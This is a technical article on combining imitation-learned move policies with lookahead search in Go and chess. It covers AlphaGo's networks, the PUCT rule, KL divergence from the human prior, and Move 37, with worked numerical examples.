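# Adding lookahead search to a policy that imitates people, and how its play departs from human play

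## Imitating people, searching ahead and measuring how human a move is

A game-playing program can learn by copying people. A neural network learns from a large collection of recorded games to predict the move a person made in each position, and the program plays the predicted move. A program can also look ahead by trying moves, considering the replies, judging the resulting positions and picking a move that leads to a good one. Combining the two methods makes the program much stronger, but its play is no longer a copy of human play.

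An early, clear example comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a 12-layer network on about 27 million positions from an online Go server, each paired with the move the player chose. Without lookahead, the network played whichever move it rated most likely. The group then combined it with a search that simulated 100,000 continuations before each move, and this version beat the plain one in 87% of games. Both versions used the same network, but the plain version plays the move it predicts a person would make, while the searching version plays the move that did best in simulation, which is sometimes different. AlphaGo, which in October 2015 became the first program to beat a professional on a full-size board without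 a handicap, used the same combination.

### Policy, prior and value

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. An imitation policy, also called a behaviour-cloned policy, gets its probabilities from predicting people's moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the AlphaGo paper, took positions from human games and adjusted the network's weights to raise the probability of the move the human chose. This step doesn't take winning into account, so if most people make the same blunder in a position, the network is trained to predict that blunder.

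Take a chess position that club players reach all the time: 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 Nf6 4.Ng5 d5 5.exd5. White has just captured a pawn in the centre, and the obvious thing for Black to do is take back with the knight, 5...Nxd5. It is also risky. White can give up a knight on f7, and once Black's king has captured it, a queen check on f3 also attacks the knight on d5. The only way to keep that knight is to walk the king to e6, out in the open. Strong players mostly prefer 5...Na5, which hits White's bishop instead, and a few try the pawn thrust 5...b5. Suppose an imitation policy built from club games gives 60% to Nxd5, 38% to Na5 and 2% to b5. (These figures are invented, and they ignore Black's other moves.)

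When a search starts from such probabilities, they are called its prior because they are assigned to the moves before any lookahead. "Prior" describes how the probabilities are used, and the same network may be used with or without a search. *Convolutional Monte Carlo Rollouts in Go* (2015) uses "policy network" for any move predictor and "prior policy network" for one that feeds a search.

A value estimate, by contrast, predicts how well the game will turn out from a position, for example on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The estimate for a particular move is written Q. These estimates depend on who is assumed to play the rest of the game. In the chess example, Black's prospects after 5...Nxd5 are poor against an opponent who knows the knight sacrifice but decent against one who doesn't. Silver and colleagues define the value of a position relative to a policy that plays both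 sides, because the value under perfect play, which would be preferable, is infeasible to compute in Go.

Lookahead search is any procedure that tries out moves and replies in a model of the game, estimates the value of the positions it reaches, and uses the results to choose a move. Here it would follow 5...Nxd5 6.Nxf7, give the recapture a low value, and shift probability towards 5...Na5. The resulting new set of probabilities over the same moves is called the searched policy.

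*Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) contrasts experts, who can pick out promising moves at a glance without any mental simulation, with the Go programs of the time, which simulated thousands of future positions and made little use of patterns. An imitation policy resembles the expert's glance, since it picks moves without simulating future positions. But people also read ahead, and their recorded moves reflect both abilities, so the network has to reproduce in a single pass some choices that took a person several minutes.

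### What an Elo gap means

Playing strength usually comes as an Elo rating, a number fitted to the results of games within a pool of players. Only differences matter. Silver and colleagues equate a gap of 230 points with a 79% chance of winning, roughly one amateur rank in Go. The usual formula, for a gap of d points and with a draw counted as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

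so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and two steps of 230 give about 93%. Small gaps can look dramatic on a scoreboard. *truth from zero* (2017), a blog post about AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, points out that its 64–36 margin over the chess engine Stockfish comes to only 100 points.

Chess ratings run from about 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans, though the exact numbers vary with the player pool and the rating system (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, *Chessformer*, 2026). Even one website can have several scales. On the chess server Lichess, a player rated 1800 in rapid games is significantly weaker than one rated 1800 in the faster blitz games (*Learning to Imitate with Less*, 2025).

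A rating also doesn't measure style. Two players can both be rated 1500 and make their mistakes in different positions. Early attempts at human-like chess weakened a superhuman engine until its results matched a person's. *Otter* (2026) explains that this failed because it changed the engine's strength without bringing its choices closer to the ones people make.

### Measuring likeness to people

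The standard measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's first choice is the move a person played. The highest achievable score is well below 100%, because people play different moves in the same position. Maddison and colleagues gave their test to a 6-dan amateur, one of the paper's authors, who matched the recorded move only about 52% of the time (±6 points). A model's score in the fifties may therefore be much better than it sounds.

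Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of test positions. Benchmarks commonly drop the first ten plies (a ply is one move by one side) and moves made in severe time trouble, as *UniMaia* (2026) describes, because memorised openings and last-second scrambles add noise. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) tested Monroe and colleagues' largest model on two sets of positions. It scored 57.5% on blitz positions filtered this way and 55.5% on a full set that included openings, scrambles and other game speeds. Accuracies from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless the test sets match.

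Accuracy also depends only on which move the model ranks first, so a policy that puts 51% on the recapture scores the same as one that puts 99% on it whenever a person recaptures. Log loss distinguishes the two. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the move the person played, averaged over positions. With the invented prior above, the loss is 0.51 if the person plays Nxd5, 0.97 for Na5 and 3.91 for b5. Lower is better, and training an imitation policy to maximise the likelihood of human moves is the same as minimising this loss. Some papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the log loss. *UniMaia* also reports the plain average probability on the human move, which penalises low probabilities much less. Cutting a rare move from 2% to 0.02% barely changes that average, but it adds 4.6 to the log loss for each position where someone plays the move.

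The loss is infinite when a policy gives zero probability to the move a person chose. This can happen with search, because a short search may never try that move. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* and had to smooth the searched policy before they could score it.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two whole distributions. For distributions p and r over the same moves,

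KL(p‖r) = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / r(a) ),

with the sum running over the moves a. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Swapping p and r generally changes the answer. The table takes the invented prior and two invented searches, one that all but abandons the recapture and one that puts half its weight on b5.

| | Nxd5 | Na5 | b5 | KL(search‖prior) | KL(prior‖search) |
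|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Search that abandons Nxd5 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 2.10 |
| Search that takes up b5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.27 | 0.60 |

For the search that abandons the recapture, the search-first sum is 0.01·ln(0.01/0.60) + 0.97·ln(0.97/0.38) + 0.02·ln(0.02/0.02), which is −0.04 + 0.91 + 0 = 0.87. The prior-first sum is 0.60·ln(0.60/0.01) + 0.38·ln(0.38/0.97) + 0, which is 2.46 − 0.36 = 2.10.

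The two orders rank the searches differently by how far they have moved from the prior. KL(search‖prior) weights each move by how often the search plays it, so it is high when the search often plays moves to which the prior gives almost no probability. The move b5, now 25 times likelier, adds 1.61 on its own, and the two moves that lost weight bring the total down to 1.27. KL(prior‖search) weights each move by how often the prior plays it, so it is high when the search gives up popular moves. For example, a search that always plays Na5 scores only 0.97 on KL(search‖prior) but infinity on KL(prior‖search).

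The literature uses both orders of the KL divergence, sometimes in one paper, so a KL figure is of little use unless its order is given. Jacob and colleagues put the prior first when they describe what AlphaGo-style search implicitly does, but put the searched policy first in the penalty of their own algorithm.

### Two distances

All of this arithmetic measures departure from the imitation policy, which is the distance between the search and the prior, a network's output. Drift from human play is a separate quantity, the distance between the searched policy's choices and those of real people. If the imitation policy copied people perfectly, the two distances would be equal, and any search that changed the probabilities would make play less human.

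It isn't a perfect copy, so the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the people of interest are fairly strong players who choose Nxd5 20% of the time, Na5 75% and b5 5%, while the imitation policy still gives these moves 60%, 38% and 2%.

| | Nxd5 | Na5 | b5 | Departure: KL(search‖prior) | Drift: KL(people‖policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.34 |
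| Light search | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Heavy search | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.45 |

Departure increases all the way down the table, while drift shrinks almost to zero and then grows larger than it was at the start. The arithmetic shows only that this is possible, and experiments are needed to find out whether real searches behave this way.

Departure is also much easier to measure than drift, because the computer has both distributions and can compare them exactly. Nobody has the full distribution of human moves in a given middlegame position, since the record usually contains only one game that reached it, and so only one move. But log loss averaged over many positions equals the KL divergence from people to the model plus a constant that reflects how varied human choices are. This constant is unknown but is the same for every model on the same test set, so researchers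 can tell which of two policies has less drift, even though they can't measure the drift itself.

Networks trained to imitate people copy them imperfectly, partly because they lack information. Monroe and colleagues point out that players form plans and follow them, so a choice may depend on earlier moves, which a network given only the current board can't take into account. Averaging also causes errors. Jacob and colleagues discuss the Maia models, a family of chess networks that each copy players in one rating band, and report that the weakest of them appear to outplay the people they imitate, at least when they stick to their most likely moves. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most popular move in a position is often sound, and a network that keeps choosing it leaves out the individual blunders. The strongest Maia model, by contrast, plays clearly worse than the 1900-rated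 players it copies, except in very fast games. Jacob and colleagues suggest this is because strong players plan more deeply, which fits the result but is a hypothesis about people drawn from the behaviour of models.

Human play also varies, partly with the player's rating. The Go server's archive contained more games by lower-ranked players, so a network trained on it without accounting for rank would mostly have imitated weaker players. Maddison and colleagues gave the network the player's rank as an input to correct for this.

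How people play also depends on how much time they have left. In Dziwniel and Lu's Lichess data, people's moves were worse than an engine's best by an average of 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) when more than half the clock remained, and by 136 when less than 5% did. A network trained without clock times learns "a single averaged policy", which is too weak to match players with plenty of time and too strong to match those who are running out. According to *Otter*, time pressure also pushes people towards forcing tactical lines and away from slower plans. Dziwniel and Lu caution that their results describe models fitted to Lichess games, and that people may play differently on other sites or over a physical board.

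Drift from human play also depends on the era of the players used for comparison. Jacob and colleagues trained their Go network on professional games from 1900 through 2014. These games span more than a century of changing fashion and end just before programs began to beat professionals. Search could shift the network towards moves that no professional in 1950 would have considered but that some professional today plays routinely. Its drift would then be large when measured against the 1950 professional and small when measured against today's, even though its departure from the imitation policy would be the same in both cases.

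## How AlphaGo searched over a policy learned from human games

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil. The program started from human games, but Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, wrote that the goal was to beat the best human players, "not just mimic them", in *AlphaGo*, the company's blog post announcing the result.

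### The learned parts

AlphaGo has four main learned parts, and two of them copy people.

AlphaGo's imitation policy is a 13-layer network trained by supervised learning. Silver and colleagues took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS server, all by players ranked 6 to 9 dan (dan are the ranks of strong players, and 9 is the highest). They held back the first million positions as a test set and trained on the rest for about three weeks. The network that AlphaGo used in play predicted the human's move in 55.4% of test positions. The usually quoted figure of 57.0% is for a larger version that averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of each board.

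The group used the less accurate network because it was faster, taking 4.8 milliseconds per position while the larger one took 55.3. When each network played the move it rated most probable, without search, the larger one won 69% of the games. When each guided AlphaGo's search, the larger one won 5%, because its slowness left time for far fewer simulations. Accuracy helped when speed was equal. A version that received only 4 of the 48 input planes describing the board also took 4.8 milliseconds but predicted only 47.6% of human moves, and inside the search it won 15% of its games against the standard network.

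The rollout policy also imitates people, but crudely. The search uses it to play a game out very quickly to the end and determine the winner. It adds up weights for small local patterns, such as the 3-by-3 square around a candidate move, and matches the human move only 24.2% of the time. However, it takes 2 microseconds per move, compared with about 3 milliseconds for the supervised network. Silver and colleagues trained it on 8 million positions from human games on another server, Tygem.

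The self-play policy started with the weights of the supervised network. It then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each batch of games, training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. Training took one day and about 1.3 million games. The resulting policy beat the supervised network in more than 80% of games when neither used search.

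The value network predicts who will win from a given position. Silver and colleagues first trained it on human games, but it memorised the results. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so the network could recognise the game instead of evaluating the position. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The group then generated 30 million games by machine. In each game, the supervised policy played up to a random point, the program made one random legal move, and the self-play policy finished the game for both sides. The group kept only the position just after the random move, paired with the final result, as a training example. With this training data, the two errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

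The supervised policy and the rollout policy learned from human moves, while the self-play policy and the value network learned from the results of machine games. Human play still influenced the machine-trained parts. The self-play policy started as a copy of the supervised policy, and the value network learned from positions in games whose openings imitated human play. The inputs also contain some human knowledge of Go, including a feature that works out whether a standard chasing sequence, called a ladder, succeeds.

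The self-play policy doesn't run during a match. Its contribution is the value network.

### One simulation, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of positions, starting from the one on the board. For each move a in a position s, the tree stores the prior P(s,a), the number N(s,a) of simulations that have gone through the move, and their average result Q(s,a). Each simulation has four steps.

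**Selection.** Starting from the current position, the search follows the move with the highest score, then does the same in the position that results, until it reaches the edge of the tree. The score comes from the PUCT rule:

score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where the sum runs over all moves b in the position. The second term is a bonus for exploration. It is proportional to the prior, so the search looks early at moves that people are likely to play, and it shrinks as a move collects visits of its own. Silver and colleagues set the exploration constant c to 5 for the Fan Hui match. At the opponent's turns the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

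The chess position from the previous section shows the arithmetic. Suppose 100 simulations have already run, with these invented visit counts and values:

| | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nxd5 | 0.60 | 50 | −0.20 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Na5 | 0.38 | 48 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| b5 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

For Nxd5 the bonus is 5 × 0.60 × 10 / 51, or 0.59. The next simulation goes through Na5, although Nxd5 has the larger prior and the larger bonus. At this point the bonuses are bigger than the differences in value. If all the visit counts were 100 times larger, the bonuses would fall to about 0.06, 0.04 and 0.05, and the value estimates would largely determine which move the search tries next.

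**Expansion.** AlphaGo adds a position to the tree only after more than about 40 simulations have passed through the move leading to it, and it adjusts this threshold so that the supervised network can keep up with the new positions. A new position first gets temporary priors from the tree policy, a pattern-based predictor much like the rollout policy but with more features. Once the supervised network has computed its probabilities, they replace these priors.

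The program also adjusts those probabilities with a softmax temperature of 0.67, and the published description doesn't make fully clear whether this sharpens or flattens them. Conventionally, a temperature below 1 sharpens a distribution, which would turn the chess prior of 60%, 38% and 2% into about 66%, 33% and 0.4%. But Silver and colleagues write the setting as a superscript on the policy. If that superscript is an exponent, it flattens the prior to about 54%, 40% and 6%, which gives the unlikely move b5 about 13 times as much weight as sharpening would.

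**Evaluation.** The program judges the position at the end of the path in two ways. The value network gives a number v between −1 and 1, and the rollout policy plays the game to its end, which gives z, either +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The evaluation is

V = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z,

with λ set to 0.5, an equal mix. If the value network gives 0.2 and the rollout ends in a win, V is 0.6. If the rollout ends in a loss, V is −0.4. One rollout is therefore a very noisy judge, and it becomes useful only as the average of many.

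During **backup**, the program passes the result back up the path, adding one visit to each move and setting the move's Q to the average of all the evaluations that have passed through it. Because 40 simulations run in parallel, the program temporarily records three extra losses on any path in progress, which steers the other simulations toward different paths.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits from the current position. Choosing the move with the highest Q would be riskier, because a few lucky results can give a barely explored move a high average. If the most visited move doesn't also have the highest Q, the match version searches for longer. After the opponent replies, AlphaGo keeps the part of the tree that is still relevant and continues from there. It resigns when it estimates that its best move has less than a 10% chance of winning.

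### What each part contributed

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between complete and incomplete versions of AlphaGo to measure how much each part contributed. Each version had 5 seconds per move on the same machine, with 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors (GPUs).

| Version | Prior | Value network | Rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | supervised network | yes | yes | 2890 |
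| Rollouts only | supervised network | no | yes | 2416 |
| Value network only | supervised network | yes | no | 2177 |
| Full search, weak prior | pattern-based | yes | yes | 2077 |
| Value network only, weak prior | pattern-based | yes | no | 1655 |
| Supervised policy, no search | – | no | no | 1517 |
| Rollouts only, weak prior | pattern-based | no | yes | 1457 |

The full search is rated 1,373 points above the supervised policy alone. Both use the same model of human play, so the difference comes from the combination of lookahead, value network and rollouts, not from better imitation. A player that far ahead should win more than 99.9% of games. On the same scale, Fan Hui was rated 2908 and Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program, was rated 1929.

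Replacing the supervised network with the pattern-based prior, with everything else unchanged, lowers AlphaGo's rating by 813 points. This compares a good predictor of strong moves with a poor one. It shows how much a search depends on the quality of its suggestions, because a typical Go position has around 250 legal moves and the program can look deeply at only a few. The drop doesn't measure the value of human knowledge or show how a search would do with no human data, because the pattern-based prior is closely related to a rollout policy that also learned from human games.

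Removing the rollouts lowers AlphaGo's Elo rating by 713 points, and removing the value network lowers it by 474. Both versions keep the supervised prior, so they differ from the full program only in how they evaluate positions. Silver and colleagues regard the two evaluation methods as complementary because the value network approximates the result of games between strong players, while a rollout plays a weaker game but scores the final board exactly.

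The contributions aren't additive. Adding a value network to a rollout-only search gains 474 points with the supervised prior and 620 with the weak one. The versions also had equal time, but not necessarily equal numbers of simulations. For example, the full search split its GPUs between the policy and value networks, while the version with the weak prior could use all eight for the value network.

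Some individual pairings differ from what the ratings predict. In the table of pairings that Silver and colleagues published, the full search with the weak prior won only 52% of its games against the supervised policy playing without search (95% interval 35% to 67%), although the 560-point gap between their ratings implies about 96%. A single rating per program can't capture a pairing like this one. The rollout-only search beat the version with only a value network in 61% of games, while their ratings imply 80%. The broad ordering against a pool of opponents is convincing, but the exact gaps are less trustworthy.

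More computation made the full program stronger, but with diminishing returns. In a separate test at 2 seconds per move, increasing the number of parallel search threads from 1 to 40 raised the rating from 2203 to 2890. A version running on many machines, with 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs, reached 3140, and increasing these to 1,920 and 280 added only 28 points.

### Human suggestions and machine judgement

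Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better with the supervised policy as its prior than with the self-play policy, even though the self-play policy won more than four out of five games between the two. They wrote that this was "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", while training on wins favours the single best move.

"Presumably" marks this as a guess, though it fits the PUCT rule well. The self-play policy is scored on the move it plays, so its training does little to preserve the sensible second and third choices that a search can use. If a prior puts 99% on one move and that move turns out to be bad, the alternatives receive almost no bonus and the search is slow to reach them. A model of many people spreads its probability more widely, since people disagree.

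But the evidence is limited. No version in the component tournament used the self-play policy as its prior, so we can't tell from the ratings how large the difference was. A higher exploration constant or a temperature that flattened the prior might also have compensated for a narrow prior, so the result may depend partly on AlphaGo's settings. The result also doesn't show that strong search needs human games, because AlphaGo Zero, a later version, learned without any.

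The value network, by contrast, worked better when trained on games finished by the self-play policy than on games finished by the supervised policy. This is probably because, as with 5...Nxd5 in the chess example, value estimates based on weaker play overrate risky moves, and a program that has to beat strong opponents needs to rate those moves lower.

AlphaGo used a policy trained to predict human moves to guide its search, but its evaluations of positions came largely from games that no person played. When the policy and the evaluations favoured different moves, the search first explored the moves the policy favoured, but enough simulations could shift most of the visits to a move that a person would hardly ever play.

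### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, and won four of them. It played Black in game 2 and won by resignation (Wikipedia, *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*). Move 37 of that game was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge, which is higher than players normally make such a move. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where it was needed for AlphaGo to win.

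On its page about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind describes the move as one that "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", a figure that became famous along with the move. The company does not explain there how it calculated the figure. The number is clearly rounded, because the same page gives identical odds for Lee's move 78 in game 4, the one game that AlphaGo lost.

The natural interpretation of the 1 in 10,000 figure is that it is AlphaGo's prior, a probability from a network that predicts human moves. If so, it is an estimate of how often players like those in the training data would choose the move in that position. Those players were high-ranked users of an online server, a different population from professionals in a championship match.

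The position had probably never occurred before, so the 1 in 10,000 figure is a model's extrapolation rather than a count. The network's accuracy score of 55.4% reflects only its first choices, so it doesn't show how good this estimate is. A proper test would be to collect all the moves to which the network gives a probability of about 1 in 10,000 and check whether people play one in 10,000 of them. Even a good result would show only that such estimates are accurate on average, not that this one is.

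A human-trained network puts most of its probability on a handful of some 250 legal moves, so it has to give tiny probabilities to a great many others, most of which are simply bad. Move 37 stands out because the search chose it despite its low probability. That probability measures departure from the imitation policy, as defined in the previous section. If the search settles on a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000, the probability ratio is 10,000, and KL(search‖prior) for that position is ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. In the chess example, where the search abandoned the recapture, it was 0.87 nats. But this is one position, picked because it was so surprising, so it can't show how far AlphaGo strayed from human play over a whole game.

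It is uncertain which part of AlphaGo found move 37. In a speculative blog post, *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey argues that the move's high value must have come from the value network, because the rollout policy learned from human positions. That doesn't quite follow, because a rollout starts after the move has been played. The rollout policy can win from the resulting position without having to suggest move 37 itself.

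Bailey also asks whether the search might never have tried the move, given such a small prior. The PUCT rule allows a rough answer. With c at 5, a move with a prior of 0.0001 and no visits has a bonus of 0.0005 times the square root of the number of simulations so far. If an untried move counts as having a value of 0 and the best alternative scores 0.1, the search first tries the unlikely move after 40,000 simulations. Silver and colleagues report roughly 1,000 rollouts per second per processor thread, so a machine with more than a thousand processors could run that many simulations in well under a second.

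The temperature could change this answer completely. If 1 in 10,000 is the move's probability before adjustment, flattening the probabilities would lead the search to first try the move after a few hundred simulations, while sharpening them would delay that to a hundred million or more. The published settings also describe the version that played Fan Hui, five months before the match with Lee, and DeepMind may have changed them in between. The search could probably have found the move easily, but there isn't enough public information to be sure.

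People may also become more or less likely to play a move after seeing a machine play it. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that by October 2017 professionals were copying some of AlphaGo's unorthodox openings in tournaments. One was an early invasion of the corner at the point three lines in from each edge, which hadn't yet clearly improved their results. A network trained on games from after the match would give such moves a larger prior, so a search that chose them would depart less from its imitation policy even if it played the same game.

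## How search weighs the human prior against estimated value

How far AlphaGo's search moves from its human prior depends on how many simulations it runs, and a formula describes this relationship. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the search approximately solves an optimisation problem that rewards a policy for playing high-value moves and penalises it for differing from the prior.

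The analysis covers both AlphaGo and its successors because they use essentially the same search. The later programs learn the prior from their own games rather than from people, but the mathematics is the same. When the prior imitates people, as in AlphaGo, the distance in the formula measures how far the search departs from the imitation policy.

### The objective behind the PUCT rule

Write q(a) for the value estimate of move a, y(a) for the probability a policy gives it, and N for the number of simulations run from the position. Grill and colleagues found that the search divides its visits among the moves in roughly the proportions y that maximise

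Σ y(a) · q(a) − λ · KL(prior‖y), with λ = c · √N / (number of actions + N).

The first term is the average value of the moves when a player picks them in proportions y. The second is the penalty for moving away from the prior, and λ sets its size. The best policy is the prior when λ is very large, and it always plays the highest-valued move when λ is zero.

The link to the PUCT rule takes only a little algebra. The rule's exploration bonus is c × prior × √N / (1 + visits). Count one extra visit for every move, so that no move has a share of zero, and define a move's share as (1 + visits) / (number of actions + N). The score then becomes

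score(a) = q(a) + λ · prior(a) / share(a).

The bonus depends on how a move's share of the visits compares with its prior. A move with a prior of 10% gets a bonus of 2λ if it has had 5% of the visits, and λ/2 if it has had 20%.

This score is also the rate at which the objective rises as y(a) increases. In −λ · KL(prior‖y), only the term λ · prior(a) · ln y(a) depends on y(a), and its derivative is λ · prior(a) / y(a). Each simulation therefore goes to the move whose extra visit raises the objective fastest.

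Grill and colleagues also prove that the chosen move never has more than its optimal share of visits when it is chosen, so visiting it moves the shares towards the optimum. If the optimum doesn't change, no share differs from it by more than (number of actions − 1) / (number of actions + N), where N is the number of simulations. With 800 simulations, this bound is about a quarter of a percentage point for three moves, but 24 points for the 250 or so legal moves of a Go position. The guarantee is therefore weak in Go, although the real error may be much smaller.

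Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describes PUCT as an empirical formula whose theoretical justification came later. The older UCT rule has a bonus that changes with √(log N / (1 + visits)), and adding a prior to it produces a penalty based on the Hellinger distance instead of KL divergence. The KL penalty thus comes from the PUCT rule rather than from tree search in general.

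Jacob and colleagues misprint this objective, with a plus sign in front of the KL term and with λ growing as c√N. With a plus sign, moving the policy away from the prior would raise the objective, and giving zero probability to any move that the prior supports would make it infinite. With λ growing, more search would tie the policy more tightly to the prior. Their commentary fits the correct version, since they write that a very large c gives back the prior and a c near zero gives the highest-valued move. The √N may come from multiplying the whole objective by N, which makes the penalty's weight roughly c√N but also multiplies the value term by N. Weichart's restatement has the minus sign and the same λ as Grill and colleagues.

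### Solving for the policy

At the maximum, every move's slope is the same. If one were higher, moving a little probability to that move would improve the objective. Call the common slope α. Then q(a) + λ · prior(a) / y(a) = α for every move, and rearranging gives

y(a) = λ · prior(a) / (α − q(a)).

α is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1. In *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, Frankston and Howard (2026) interpret α as the PUCT score that all the moves share once the search is in balance. α must be greater than the highest value, since otherwise the best move's probability would be negative or undefined, and it is at most λ above that value. A computer can find α within this range by repeatedly halving the range or by using Newton's method.

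The closer a move's value is to α, the smaller its denominator and the larger the multiple applied to its prior. Even a move with a low value gets a multiple above zero.

Once N is much larger than the number of moves, λ is close to c/√N. Four times as many simulations halve it, and a hundred times as many cut it to a tenth. (With fewer simulations than moves, λ actually rises with N, because of the extra visit counted for each move.)

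### A worked example

In an invented example with c set to 1, a position has three legal moves, called the favourite, the runner-up and the rare move. Their priors are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and their values are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60, so the best move is the one that people almost never play.

| N | λ | α | Favourite | Runner-up | Rare move | Average value | KL(search‖prior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
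| Prior only | – | – | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.509 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.133 | 0.6447 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.511 | 0.02 |
| 800 | 0.035 | 0.6006 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.565 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.6001 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.590 | 3.8 |

At N = 800, λ = √800 / 803 = 0.0352 and α = 0.60057. The favourite's probability is then 0.0352 × 0.60 / 0.10057 = 0.21. The rare move's probability is 0.0352 × 0.01 / 0.00057 = 0.62, or 62 times its prior.

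At 50 simulations the policy is still close to the prior because the bonuses are larger than the differences in value between moves. A move whose probability equals its prior gets a bonus of λ, which is 0.133 at N = 50, while the rare move's value is only 0.10 higher than the favourite's. After that the policy changes fairly suddenly, and the rare move's probability passes one half at about 460 simulations.

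Once the rare move has become the most played, the popular moves lose their share slowly. Each one's share is close to λ × prior / (best value − own value). For the favourite at N = 10,000, this is 0.01 × 0.60 / 0.10, or 6%. At N = 40,000 it would be 3%. Frankston and Howard show the same behaviour with two slot machines, each paying +1 or −1. One wins 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the search gives them equal priors at the start. The search never stops playing the worse machine, but that machine's share of the plays shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

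The effect of a budget of 800 simulations depends on c. Since λ is about c/√N, making c five times larger means the search needs 25 times as many simulations to reach the same λ. AlphaGo's c of 5 was high for its time, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning. With that setting, the example would need about 20,000 simulations to give the policy in the N = 800 row. *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021) found that a much lower c, 0.15, did best on average over budgets from 16 to 512 evaluations per move.

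The constants aren't directly comparable either, because programs measure value on different scales. The gap in value between two moves is twice as large on a scale from −1 to 1 as on one from 0 to 1, and doubling every gap has the same effect as halving c. In the program that Grill and colleagues used, the scale changes from one search to the next, because it runs from the lowest to the highest value found in the tree.

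The square root is a design choice too. The program in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) increases c slowly with the visits to a position, from about 2.5 at the start to 2.9 after 10,000 simulations and 6.4 after a million. Between 10,000 and a million simulations, its λ falls by a factor of 4.5, compared with 10 if c were constant. *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* replaces √N with an adjustable power of N, because the best constant changed with the search budget.

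### Real search doesn't hold the values fixed

The table treats the three values as known from the start. In a real search they are running averages that change as results come in, so the optimum shifts while the visits are still moving toward it.

As a result, the visit counts can lag behind the formula. Suppose the search has run 800 simulations on the favourite and the runner-up before its estimates reflect how good the rare move is. The formula would immediately give the rare move 62%, but even if every later simulation goes through it, the move needs another 800 to reach half of the total visits. Grill and colleagues criticize visit counts in general for this delay, and add that with very few simulations the counts are too coarse to express most policies.

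They tested the difference by replacing visit counts with the formula's exact solution in a scaled-down MuZero, a successor of AlphaGo that searches with a learned model of its environment. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the modified program did much better with 5 simulations per step, and the two programs reached comparable scores from about 24. At 50, using the exact solution only to choose actions brought no noticeable gain. These results fit the claim that the visit counts and the exact solution converge, at least when a search runs a few simulations per action. The evidence is indirect because the experiment compared game scores, not the two sets of probabilities.

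The values also depend on search deeper in the tree. The same rule chooses the replies in every later position, but those positions get only some of the simulations, so their λ is larger and their play stays closer to the prior. In a small one-player example from Frankston and Howard, going left ends the game with a score of 1, while going right leads to a second choice, between scores of −3 and 2. If the player picks at random there, as the uniform prior would, going right is worth −0.5 on average, less than going left. With about 500 simulations spent on the second choice, the optimised policy takes the 2 more than 99% of the time. Going right is then worth 1.98, and the optimised policy chooses it at the first choice with a probability of 98.4%. A table that kept the value of going right at −0.5 would show going left as the more likely move at every budget.

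In chess or Go, a short search may value a move as if both sides will reply much as the prior predicts. If an unusual reply a few moves later makes the move strong or refutes it, the estimated value won't reflect that until the search has visited that later position often enough.

### How long a rare move waits for its first visit

The rare move in the example could overtake the more common moves only because its value was set to 0.60 in the table from the start. A real search has to visit the move to estimate its value, and how long that takes depends on the prior.

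An unvisited move has a bonus of c × prior × √N. Suppose that the search's provisional value for it is 0.05 below the value of the best rival. Ignoring the rivals' own bonuses, the search first tries the move when

c × prior × √N > 0.05, or N > (0.05 / (c × prior))².

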